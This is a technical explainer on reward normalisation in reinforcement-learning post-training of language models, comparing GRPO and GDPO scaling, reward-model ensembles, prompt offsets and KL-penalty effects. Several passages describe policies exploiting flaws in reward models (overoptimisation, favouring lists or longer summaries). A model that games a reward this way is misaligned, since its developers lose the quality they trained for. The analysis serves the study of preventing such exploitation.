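GDPO scales each reward separately within a prompt's group of answers, adds the scaled rewards, then scales the totals across the whole training batch. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and scales only the sum, which can hide differences between answers.

Suppose the policy gives two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.707 and 0.707, using the n − 1 standard deviation. It gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, even though the second answer is better in both respects. GDPO gives −0.707 and 0.707 for the first pair but −1.414 and 1.414 for the second, before it scales the advantages across the batch.

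Liu, Dong and colleagues use "reward collapse" to mean GRPO's loss of this distinction, as does *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover GDPO. This adds another meaning to those described earlier. The reward hasn't become constant, because the answers in each pair still have different advantages.

The GDPO paper also claims that the method can recover a signal when the totals tie, but GDPO's formula gives no signal in the paper's example if both rewards have equal weight. In that example, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. The second reward is one minus the first, so the scaled rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero.

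Separate scaling can also change how the answers rank. Suppose one of eight answers is correct but too long. The other seven are wrong, and four of them are short enough. With equal weights, the correct answer and the four short ones all total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct answer 1.65 and each short one 0.62, because correctness is rarer in this group. If the length reward has a weight of 1.2, GRPO ranks the short answers above the correct one, but GDPO still ranks the correct answer first.

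The new order is probably better in this example, but the order depends on which other answers the policy sampled. If seven of the eight answers had been correct, a correct answer would have earned only 0.38 for correctness. Engineers who use separate scaling therefore can't assume that the policy will follow the order given by their weighted total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The largest differences in accuracy were on AIME:

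| Model | Before training | Scaling the sum | Scaling each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

All the models scored lower after training, because much of the training went into shortening their answers. For the smallest model, the share of AIME answers over the length limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO, which scales the rewards separately, lost less accuracy and met the limit more often. The paper says that GDPO consistently did better, but across all five benchmarks its accuracy was higher in ten of the fifteen comparisons, lower in four and tied in one.

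Scale can matter even more when one reward varies much more than another. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a model without correct answers or human judgements. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in each token. When they added the two rewards before scaling, the confidence reward produced a gradient 10 to 20 times stronger than the agreement reward did. Scaling the rewards separately made their gradients similar in size.

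After 280 training steps, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 46.5% when the sum of the rewards was scaled and 67.2% when each reward was scaled separately. Both runs used a penalty on the tokens most responsible for the policy's loss of randomness. When Joarder and colleagues removed that penalty but kept separate scaling, accuracy fell to 1.1% by step 260. Separate scaling corrected the imbalance between the rewards but didn't stop the policy from exploiting both.

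### What changes with a learned reward?

A reward model can give scores with many decimal places, so different answers rarely tie exactly unless the scores are rounded or clipped. A filter that drops only groups with equal rewards would therefore remove few groups. *SCOPE-RL* measures the share of prompts whose rewards vary, which shows how often a checker gives GRPO something to learn from. For a reward model, this share could be close to 100% even if the scores were random.

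There is little direct evidence on how well GRPO's division works with learned rewards. In Razin and colleagues' GRPO runs, the reward model with the lowest variance succeeded, which would make sense if division removes the disadvantage of a small variance. But the four reward models also differed in other ways, and none of the runs used GRPO without division.

Separate scaling is also used with scores that don't come from checkers. *APE* (2026), which improves prompts for generating and editing images, uses GDPO when a vision-language model provides several scores. This could amplify errors, because if the answers barely differ in one respect, the score for it might be almost entirely noise, but GDPO scales it to the same spread as the others.

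A better filter for learned rewards would look at the standard deviation before scaling. If engineers know the typical size of the reward model's errors, ν, they can estimate the reward's correlation with true quality from the unscaled standard deviation s:

√(1 − ν²/s²)

With ν at 0.5, the estimate is 0.89 when s is 1.12 and 0.20 when s is 0.51. Engineers could then drop prompts with a low estimate or give them less weight. But a standard deviation calculated from just eight answers is typically off by about a quarter, so a prompt whose true standard deviation is 0.51 could easily be measured at 0.4 or 0.6. To tell the prompts apart reliably, they would need larger groups or averages over many similar prompts.

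## Does averaging several normalised reward models flatten or reorder the signal?

Averaging usually flattens the reward a little, which often helps because much of what it removes is the models' individual errors. It can reorder answers when the models rank them differently, but it never reverses a pair that every model ranks the same way. The average becomes constant only if the models' scores cancel out, which is very unlikely across a whole dataset but can nearly happen on a particular prompt.

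### Why normalise each model first?

Christiano and colleagues usually trained three predictors for each task. They normalised each predictor separately, then averaged the three. Each predictor was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full pool. Each sample therefore repeated some comparisons and left out about 37% of them, which were used to check that predictor for overfitting.

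Without normalisation, a model whose scores vary much more than the others' would dominate the average. Suppose three reward models have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. Model 1 prefers answer B to answer A by half its standard deviation, so the gap (A's score minus B's) is −5. The other two prefer A by one standard deviation, so their gaps are both +1. The average gap is −1, so B wins. Dividing each gap by its model's standard deviation gives −0.5, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so A wins.

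Giving the models equal influence isn't always right. A model may have large gaps because it has learned more about what people prefer, or only because it trained for longer on labels it had memorised. Normalising rescales the gaps in the same way in both cases.

It is hard to tell how much the ensemble helped Christiano and colleagues. Their full method asks people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagree most. This requires more than one predictor, so their "no ensemble" runs also chose pairs at random, and comparing those runs with the full method mixes the two changes. It is cleaner to compare them with another test, which kept the ensemble but chose pairs at random. However, they report both tests only as learning curves, and their discussion doesn't single out the ensemble. They say that choosing pairs by disagreement made results worse on some tasks, so on those tasks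 the switch to random pairs could have hidden a benefit of the ensemble.

### How much does averaging shrink the reward?

Take K reward models, each with unit variance, and let ρ be the average correlation between two of them. The variance of their sum is K, from the models' own variances, plus K(K − 1)ρ, from the correlations between them. Dividing by K² gives:

variance of the average = (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

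The square root of this is the standard deviation of the averaged reward:

| Average correlation ρ | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0 | impossible | impossible |

The last row is impossible for larger ensembles because the average correlation between pairs of K models can't be lower than −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five models and −0.11 for ten.

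Averaging can improve the reward even as it lowers the standard deviation. Suppose half of each model's variance comes from the true quality of the answers and half from errors that are independent between models, so the correlation ρ between any two models is 0.5. Averaging three models leaves the variance from true quality unchanged and cuts the variance from errors to a third. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.82, but the correlation with true quality rises from 0.71 to 0.87.

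Engineers can undo the shrinkage by dividing the average by its own standard deviation. This scales every reward by the same positive factor, so the ordering doesn't change. Read literally, Christiano and colleagues' paper does this, since it describes normalising both the individual predictors and the combined reward.

However, averaging can reduce the standard deviation within prompts much more than the total. Suppose 90% of each model's variance comes from differences between prompts, which are identical across three models. The other 10% comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, which are uncorrelated across the models. The overall correlation is 0.9, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.97, a loss of 3%. But the policy learns which answers are better from the differences within prompts, and their standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.18, a loss of 42%.

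Conversely, if the models have unrelated prompt offsets, their overall correlation can be low even if they rank the answers to every prompt identically. To predict how averaging will affect training, engineers need to measure ρ within prompts.

### Can the models cancel out?

Models trained on the same comparisons, or on overlapping samples of them, learn much of the same ordering, so their scores rarely cancel across the training data. Suppose the score differences between the two items in a pair added up to zero across three models, and this happened for every pair. Then for each pair, at least one model would rank the items wrongly or score them equally, so the models' average accuracy could be no higher than 67%.

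On a single prompt, cancellation is easier. These scores have unit variance for each model:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Model 2 | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| Model 3 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model clearly separates the three answers, but the average is constant. The average correlation between models is −0.5, as the formula requires. A majority vote wouldn't rank the answers either, because two models score A above B, two score B above C, and two score C above A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox.

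If the scores cancel exactly, rescaling the average cannot recover an ordering. In practice, a small remainder is more likely. If Model 1's scores are 3% larger than in the table, the averages become 0.012, 0 and −0.012. Global scaling leaves these nearly equal, which is reasonable because the models disagree. GRPO's per-prompt scaling turns them into advantages of about 1.21, 0 and −1.21. The policy then follows Model 1's ranking at almost full strength, only because that model's scores are slightly larger.

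This is an extreme case of how averaging gives less weight to prompts on which the models disagree. With three models, the average reward's standard deviation within a prompt is 0.97 if the models' correlation there is 0.9, and 0.58 if it is zero. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes that difference, so the policy learns as much from rankings the models disagree on as from those they agree on.

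### When one model overrules the majority

The gap in an ensemble average is the average of the models' gaps. If two models prefer A to B by 0.2 and a third prefers B by 1.0, the result is:

(0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0) / 3 = −0.2

The ensemble ranks B higher although two of its three models score A higher. If the third model scored B only 0.4 higher, the answers would tie. Normalising the scores first doesn't prevent one model from outweighing the other two. It gives the models the same spread over the whole dataset, but one can still have a much larger gap on a particular pair.

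The third model may be right to override the majority, since its scores might reflect a factual error that the others missed. But B might instead exploit a flaw in the third model, and reinforcement learning tends to find such answers because they score well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) object to the mean in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* because a policy can gain from one model's overestimate even when the other models are accurate.

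They compare the mean with two more cautious rules:

- The minimum uses the lowest score that any model gives the answer.
- The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the models' scores from their mean, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three models each give answer A a score of 1, but give answer B scores of 3, 1 and 0. With λ at 0.5, the rules disagree:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
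|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.33 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | A |
| Variance penalty | 1 | 0.56 | A |

The mean and the minimum always keep an ordering that all the models share, but the variance penalty can reverse it when the size of the gap varies between models. If B's scores were 1.1, 1.1 and 5, every model would score B above A. But the mean would be 2.4 and the variance 3.38, so B's penalised score would be 0.71, below A's score of 1.

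The variance penalty is also sensitive to scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works on raw scores can make the penalty far too strong or too weak once the models are normalised.

### How prompt offsets distort the cautious rules

Each model in an ensemble can have its own prompt offsets. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum and median of the models' scores meaningless.

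Suppose three models score answer A at 0.5, 1 and 1, and answer B at 1, −1 and −1. Now subtract 5 from both of the first model's scores. It still prefers B by 0.5, so it predicts human choices exactly as before:

| Rule | Original scores of A and B | After the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 and −0.33 | −0.83 and −2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.5 and −1 | −4.5 and −4 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.81 and −0.78 | −4.19 and −3.00 |

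The mean keeps A ahead by 1.17, because the offset lowers both averages by the same amount. B overtakes A under the other two rules. The minimum now comes from the first model for both answers, so on this prompt it uses only that model's scores.

Normalising each model globally leaves these offsets in place. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small penalty to the training loss:

0.01 × (score of the chosen answer + score of the rejected answer)²

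This penalty pulls the midpoint of the two scores in each training pair towards zero without penalising the gap between them. It applies to each pair separately, so a high offset on one prompt can't cancel a low offset on another, which can happen under the batch penalty that Hong and colleagues proposed.

The penalty makes the models' offsets more alike, but it doesn't put answers to different prompts on a common scale of quality, because it pulls the midpoint of the two answers' scores to zero whether both are excellent or both are terrible. Engineers could also align the models after training by sampling several answers to a prompt and subtracting each model's mean score for those answers from its individual scores.

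Coste and colleagues describe training with the ordinary preference loss, and taking the minimum still worked well for them. Their models started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, which may have kept the offsets similar.

### What happened when researchers tested ensembles

Both studies tested whether an ensemble prevents overoptimisation, the stage of training when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality falls. Neither tested the effect of normalising the models' scores first, and their formulas combine the scores directly.

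Coste and colleagues labelled pairs of answers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for true human preferences. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the score head and the order of the data.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single model. The final true score improved by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives a maximum of 70%). With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty didn't.

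They also measured how often answers chosen or trained with an ensemble beat those from a single reward model, according to the large one. These results are for noisy labels:

| Method and size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
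| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The choice of rule for combining scores mattered more under PPO, which changes the policy, than under best-of-n, which only selects from its answers. When PPO trained the policy on the mean score of reward models with noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores rose to about 2.5 times its initial value. With a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. This suggests that the rule mattered more under PPO because the mean let the policy move towards answers that some models overrated.

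Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got a different ranking of the rules. They trained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models, again varying the seed. From these 25 models they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained network, while each member of a pretraining ensemble has its own.

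The table gives results for their largest models, with 3 billion parameters. Each ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 dialogue answers, and a larger reward model judged how often the choice beat an ordinary answer from the starting policy:

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Dialogue, fine-tuning ensemble | Dialogue, pretraining ensemble |
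|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Every rule improved on that, and the mean did best in all four columns.

The two studies' results may differ because their reward models were not equally noisy. In Coste and colleagues' study, the mean failed with small models trained on corrupted labels. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, penalising disagreement helped only the smaller models on summaries. A pretraining ensemble of 220-million-parameter models won 73.1% of the time under the mean minus the standard deviation, and 72.1% under the plain mean. Discounting answers on which the models disagree makes sense when individual models are unreliable,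 but it mostly discards useful preferences when they are more accurate.

Neither study reports a reward that became constant through averaging. In both, the averaged reward was informative enough to improve on single models.

### How different do the models need to be?

An ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. But when two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and only 40% if they didn't. Averaging models that don't share a pretrained network should therefore shrink the reward more. These ensembles also chose better answers than ensembles whose members shared one.

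*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks a measure of uncertainty that takes less compute than an ensemble, because training several networks takes a lot of it.

According to that paper, even ensembles made with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, are a burden on memory and computing time.

A design that takes even less compute puts several score heads on one shared network. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained the ten heads in parallel on about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from about 3 to 14. The gap between chosen and rejected answers also varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than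 an offset.

The heads may still have ranked the answers the same way. If one head's scores were twice another's, their gaps would differ on every pair but their orderings would be identical, and normalising would remove the difference. The correlation between heads could distinguish a difference in scale from a real disagreement, but the variance of raw scores can't.

An average of such heads also can't represent anything that a single head couldn't. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same numbers, so the average of ten heads equals a single head with averaged weights, though those weights can be better than any one head's. This limit may help explain a finding that *UMM-RM* (2025) cites from earlier work, that LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. *UMM-RM* also describes methods that average the parameters of whole reward models. These produce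 one network with one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

Banerjee and Gopalan used the disagreement between heads to strengthen the KL penalty on answers with uncertain scores. They trained 40 small GPT-2 policies this way and compared them with policies from ordinary PPO, after adjusting the penalty so that both groups moved equally far from the reference policy. A larger reward model judged the results:

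| Policy | Mean score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Cautious training | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the cautious method is less risky, and its results do vary less. But in their theory, risk is the chance of doing worse than the reference policy. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies and 27% of the ordinary ones would fall below GPT-2's mean. By that definition, the cautious policies were riskier, because they lost most of the improvement.

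### Errors that every model shares

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models make. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, each model's own errors have one of 0.4, and an error common to all the models has one of 0.3. If the three parts are independent, the correlation with true quality is:

0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4²/K)

The averaged reward's correlation with the true reward is 0.71 for one model and 0.82 for five, but adding more models can't raise it above 0.86. The correlation between the models, ρ, is 0.68, and about a quarter of that comes from shared error. A high ρ therefore keeps the averaged reward from shrinking but doesn't guarantee that what the models have in common is correct.

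Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that ensemble members shared. After training on a dialogue ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Because the members rewarded the same habits, averaging their scores or penalising disagreement could not have stopped the policy from exploiting these errors.

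### When the models become identical

Loss of diversity removes the disagreement between reward models without collapsing the reward itself. If three normalised models become identical, ρ is 1 and their average has a standard deviation of 1, so it ranks and separates answers exactly as each model does. The variance penalty is then zero, the minimum equals the mean, and the three models together give the same result as one.

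In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) train drones with REC, a method that learns from comparisons and uses the spread of an ensemble's predictions to measure uncertainty. They warn that without a countermeasure the ensemble members can converge on the same predictions, which leaves a spread near zero.

REC has two countermeasures. It adds a penalty when the average spread differs from a target of 0.05, and before each round of retraining it resets the member that did worst on the newest comparisons. The penalty alone can't ensure useful diversity, because members could meet the target by adding different constants to the same reward. Resetting gives a member new starting weights, so it may learn something different.

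In simulation, Merk and colleagues trained a drone to fly continuous loops. With labels generated from a hand-designed reward, REC reached an average score of 382, compared with 239 for a standard preference-based method and 432 for training directly on the hand-designed reward. Without resetting, REC reached 154. Each result comes from three runs, and the standard deviations between runs range from 81 to 191, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On a simpler walking task, resetting lowered the average score from 829 to 815.

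REC also rewards disagreement, whereas Coste and colleagues penalise it. REC adds a random bonus that tends to be larger where the members' predictions differ more. This makes sense because REC keeps collecting comparisons during training, so visiting uncertain situations leads to useful new labels. A fixed reward model gets no new labels, so the errors that the policy finds in those situations stay uncorrected. By design, the bonus can reorder actions whose average rewards are close.

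### Can an ensemble rescue a flat reward?

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns slowly when the reward has little variance across answers to the same prompt. Averaging in a second reward model could help if it separates answers that the first barely distinguishes. But the variance of an average is never higher than the average of the models' variances, so if every model gives nearly the same reward to all answers to a prompt, the ensemble does too.

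When all the models have sizeable gaps between their rewards for responses to the same prompt, averaging slows learning slightly unless engineers rescale the result. With three models and a correlation of 0.5 within prompts, the variance falls by a third, which raises the minimum learning time in Razin and colleagues' bound by about 14%. With no correlation, the minimum time rises by 44%.

Averaging helps when different models are flat on different prompts. Suppose one of three models gives every answer to a prompt the same score, while the other two models' scores each have unit variance across those answers and a correlation of 0.5. The average has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the policy can learn from this prompt, which it could not do with the flat model alone.

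The ordering then comes entirely from the other models, which is a drawback if the flat model was the accurate one. For example, averaging Razin and colleagues' shrunken version of ArmoRM with an ordinary learned reward model would restore the spread on the affected prompts. But ArmoRM's tiny gaps would almost never change the result, so the policy would follow the less accurate model. Normalising both models within each prompt before averaging would give ArmoRM equal weight, but it would do the same for any model whose small gaps were only noise.

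## How does a KL penalty interact with the scale of the reward?

Reward gaps and the penalty coefficient β affect the best policy only through their ratio. Dividing all rewards by a fixed number σ therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. If σ shrinks as the policy concentrates on fewer answers, as it does under GRPO, the penalty weakens during training and may no longer keep the policy close to the reference policy.

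### Deriving the best policy

For one prompt, the policy maximises:

J(π) = sum over answers y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Define a candidate policy π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective gives:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. For any two answers, it satisfies:

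π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

If every answer has the same reward, the exponential weights them all equally, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. Without the KL penalty, a constant reward would make all policies equally good.

### A constant that is not a collapse

The penalty only changes how often the policy gives each answer. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score whatever β is.

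The confusion arises because the penalty can be folded into the reward, as Korbak and colleagues do when they define a new reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). By the rearranged equation above, this penalised reward equals β log Z for every answer once the policy is optimal. For the answers about the sky, with equal reference probabilities and β at 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
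| Probability under the best policy | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Penalty | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Penalised reward | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The bottom row is constant because the policy has finished learning. The reward model ranks and separates the answers as before, so engineers can check it by looking at the raw scores.

### Why scale and β are one setting

Dividing the rewards by σ changes the exponent from r/β to r/(σβ), which is what the original rewards would give with a coefficient of σβ. The table multiplies the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 by different numbers and leaves β at 1:

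| Rewards multiplied by | Equivalent β for the original rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Small gaps between the rewards for different answers are therefore a bigger problem with a KL penalty than without one. A reward that ranks answers correctly but barely separates them makes learning slow when there is no penalty, but with a fixed penalty coefficient β, the policy stays close to the reference policy however long it trains.

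Xiao and colleagues use this equivalence in their experiments. They divide the reward by β, leave the penalty's coefficient at 1, and tune β as a parameter of the reward. The two versions have the same best policy, but one objective is β times the other, so plain gradient ascent takes steps of different sizes.

### Why Llama 2 rescaled its scores

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, explains that Meta rescaled the reward partly to balance it with the KL penalty. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. The policy received the safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score.

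Meta then reversed the sigmoid that had squeezed the scores into this range. This widens the gaps between scores near the limits, so 0.98 and 0.99 become 3.89 and 4.60. Finally, it "whitened" the results, a common name for scaling to unit variance. Meta describes this step as important for stability and for balancing the reward with the penalty.

As in Ziegler and colleagues' work, scaling the reward also prevents retraining from changing its balance with the KL penalty. Without scaling, doubling every reward gap would have the same effect as halving β. Scaling can't cancel a change that doubles the gaps on some pairs but not on others.

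Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. At 0.01, a reward gap of one standard deviation would multiply the odds of the better answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, under the best policy, but training stops long before reaching it. In practice, such a small β restrains the policy only weakly. An answer that has become e²⁰ times as likely as it was under the reference policy incurs a penalty of only 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation of the reward.

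### What recent recipes do

GRPO scales the rewards within each prompt but adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so the scaling doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty's coefficient is often small. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) cites a default of 0.04 in Hugging Face's TRL library at the time. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites 0.001 for test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Hwang and Hwang use no KL penalty in their own version.

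Some code has included a penalty that didn't work as intended. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) cites a finding by Tang and Munos that many open-source implementations computed its gradient incorrectly. They estimated the divergence from sampled answers and then differentiated the estimate. This ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which answers it samples, so an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient. If the samples come from the current policy, three common estimates give:

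| Estimate for each sampled answer | Average gradient after differentiating |
|---|---|
| log(π/π₀) | Zero |
| ½ [log(π/π₀)]² | The gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀), as intended |
| π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1 | The gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse divergence |

The first estimate is correct on average, but differentiating it adds only noise to the update, so no value of β would keep the policy close to the reference model. The second is biased but has the right gradient. GRPO uses the third, and Vojnovic and Yun show that this makes its penalty act as the reverse KL divergence.

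### When the divisor shrinks with the policy

Dividing the reward by a σ measured once before training has the same effect as multiplying β by a constant. GRPO instead recomputes σ from the current policy's answers. As the policy concentrates on the best answer, its rewards vary less and σ falls. Vojnovic and Yun show that the effective coefficient is βσ, so the penalty weakens too, which lets the policy concentrate further and lowers σ again.

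Whether this feedback ever stops depends on β. Assume large groups, exact gradients and the ordinary KL penalty, and write η for the inverse of the effective coefficient, so η = 1/(βσ). A policy at rest must be the best policy for its own effective coefficient, so it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(ηr(y)). Its rewards have a standard deviation that depends on η, written σ(η). Putting the two conditions together gives:

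η × σ(η) = 1/β

For three equally likely answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

| η | Probability of A | σ(η) | η × σ(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.685 | 57% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.9 | 85% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 4.35 | 98.7% | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The last column, ησ, rises to about 0.80 and then falls, because σ eventually shrinks faster than η grows. If β is 2, ησ must equal 0.5. A policy that starts at the reference policy settles at an η of about 0.685, where it gives A 57% of the time. The other solution, at an η of 4.35, is unstable. A policy that starts beyond it, already giving A more than 98.7% of the time, moves towards giving A every time.

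If β is 1, there is no resting point, because the product would have to equal 1 and never does. If the policy fully adapts to each value of σ before the code recomputes it, the probability of A rises from 33% to 72%, 82%, 88%, 93%, 97% and 99.8%, and continues towards 100%. Without division by σ, the probability would have stopped at 67% for the same β. In this example, every β below about 1.25 leads to a deterministic policy.

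Vojnovic and Yun prove the corresponding result for two answers. The better answer gets all the probability when β is small enough, and there are two stationary points when β is large enough. If the two answers start out equally likely, the boundary between these cases is at a β of about 1.5.

When rewards are divided by σ, the size of the gaps between them makes no difference, because σ scales with the gaps. Rewards of 0.702, 0.701 and 0.700 lead to the same policies as 2, 1 and 0. Without the division, a β of 0.04 would keep the policy close to the reference policy, with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. The penalty normally stops a policy from acting on tiny gaps, whether they are real preferences or noise, and dividing by σ removes that protection.

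### What changes in real training

Real groups are finite, which stops the divisor from shrinking to zero. In a group of eight where one answer scores lower and the other seven tie, the standard deviation is 0.33 times the gap. If all eight tie, the reward gives no push at all. Take two equally likely answers with different rewards and keep the other assumptions, including a β of 1. The better answer ends up with:

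| Answers in each group | Final probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 64 | 99.96% |
| No limit | 100% |

Small groups therefore avoid the complete runaway, but larger groups come close to it.

The constant ε in GRPO's divisor hardly helps. If ε is 0.0001 and β is 1, η can't rise above 10,000, but the policy would already be practically deterministic by then. Clipping limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, so it slows the policy's change. Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out of their analysis because small enough updates never reach the limit.

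GRPO's use of the reverse divergence matters more. KL(π₀ ‖ π) grows without limit as the policy stops giving any answer that the reference policy sometimes gives, so it always prevents complete determinism. In large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's condition for a resting policy is:

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − [r(y) − average reward] / (βσ))

In the three-answer example with β at 1, this gives A a probability of 74%, B 17% and C 9%, so the runaway disappears. But with β at 0.04, A gets about 99.9%. For two answers, Vojnovic and Yun prove that the better one gets at least 1/(1 + β²), which is 99.8% at this β, even if the reference policy rarely gave it. They conclude that with typical coefficients the final policy may mostly reflect the reward.

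If the code subtracts the ordinary KL penalty from the reward before scaling the group, the division applies to both the reward and the penalty. All the penalised rewards are equal at the ordinary best policy, so every advantage there is zero and the policy can stay there. The feedback is also weaker when the divisor comes from the whole batch, because differences between the prompts' mean scores keep the divisor above zero.

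### A test of the division effect

Hwang and Hwang studied what keeps a policy spread over several answers when it trains on TTRL's majority reward. They prove that dividing both the reward and the spreading term by the same standard deviation σ does not change the resting points. Dividing only the reward effectively multiplies the spreading term's coefficient c by σ, just as it does the KL coefficient β.

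In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer ten-option questions with a single letter. The spreading term pulled the policy towards giving every letter equally often, as GRPO's penalty does when the reference policy is uniform. They measured how large the term's coefficient had to be before a collapsed policy spread out again. Their theory predicted that dividing only the reward would raise this minimum by a factor of 2.07, and the measured factors were 1.89 to 2.13.

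In another, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, with groups of eight and a bonus for rare answers. They added the bonus either to the reward before division or to the advantage after it, with the same coefficient of 0.6:

| Position of the bonus | Share of problems collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 66% to 79% |
| Before division | 0% to 1.9% |
| After division | 62% to 77% |

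After division, the bonus needed a coefficient between 1.2 and 1.8 to prevent collapse, compared with 0.45 to 0.6 before division. Each range covers five or six runs. Keeping the policy spread out with the early bonus lowered the chance that a single sampled answer was right from 48.1% to 36.5%, but raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right from 56.1% to 71.0%.

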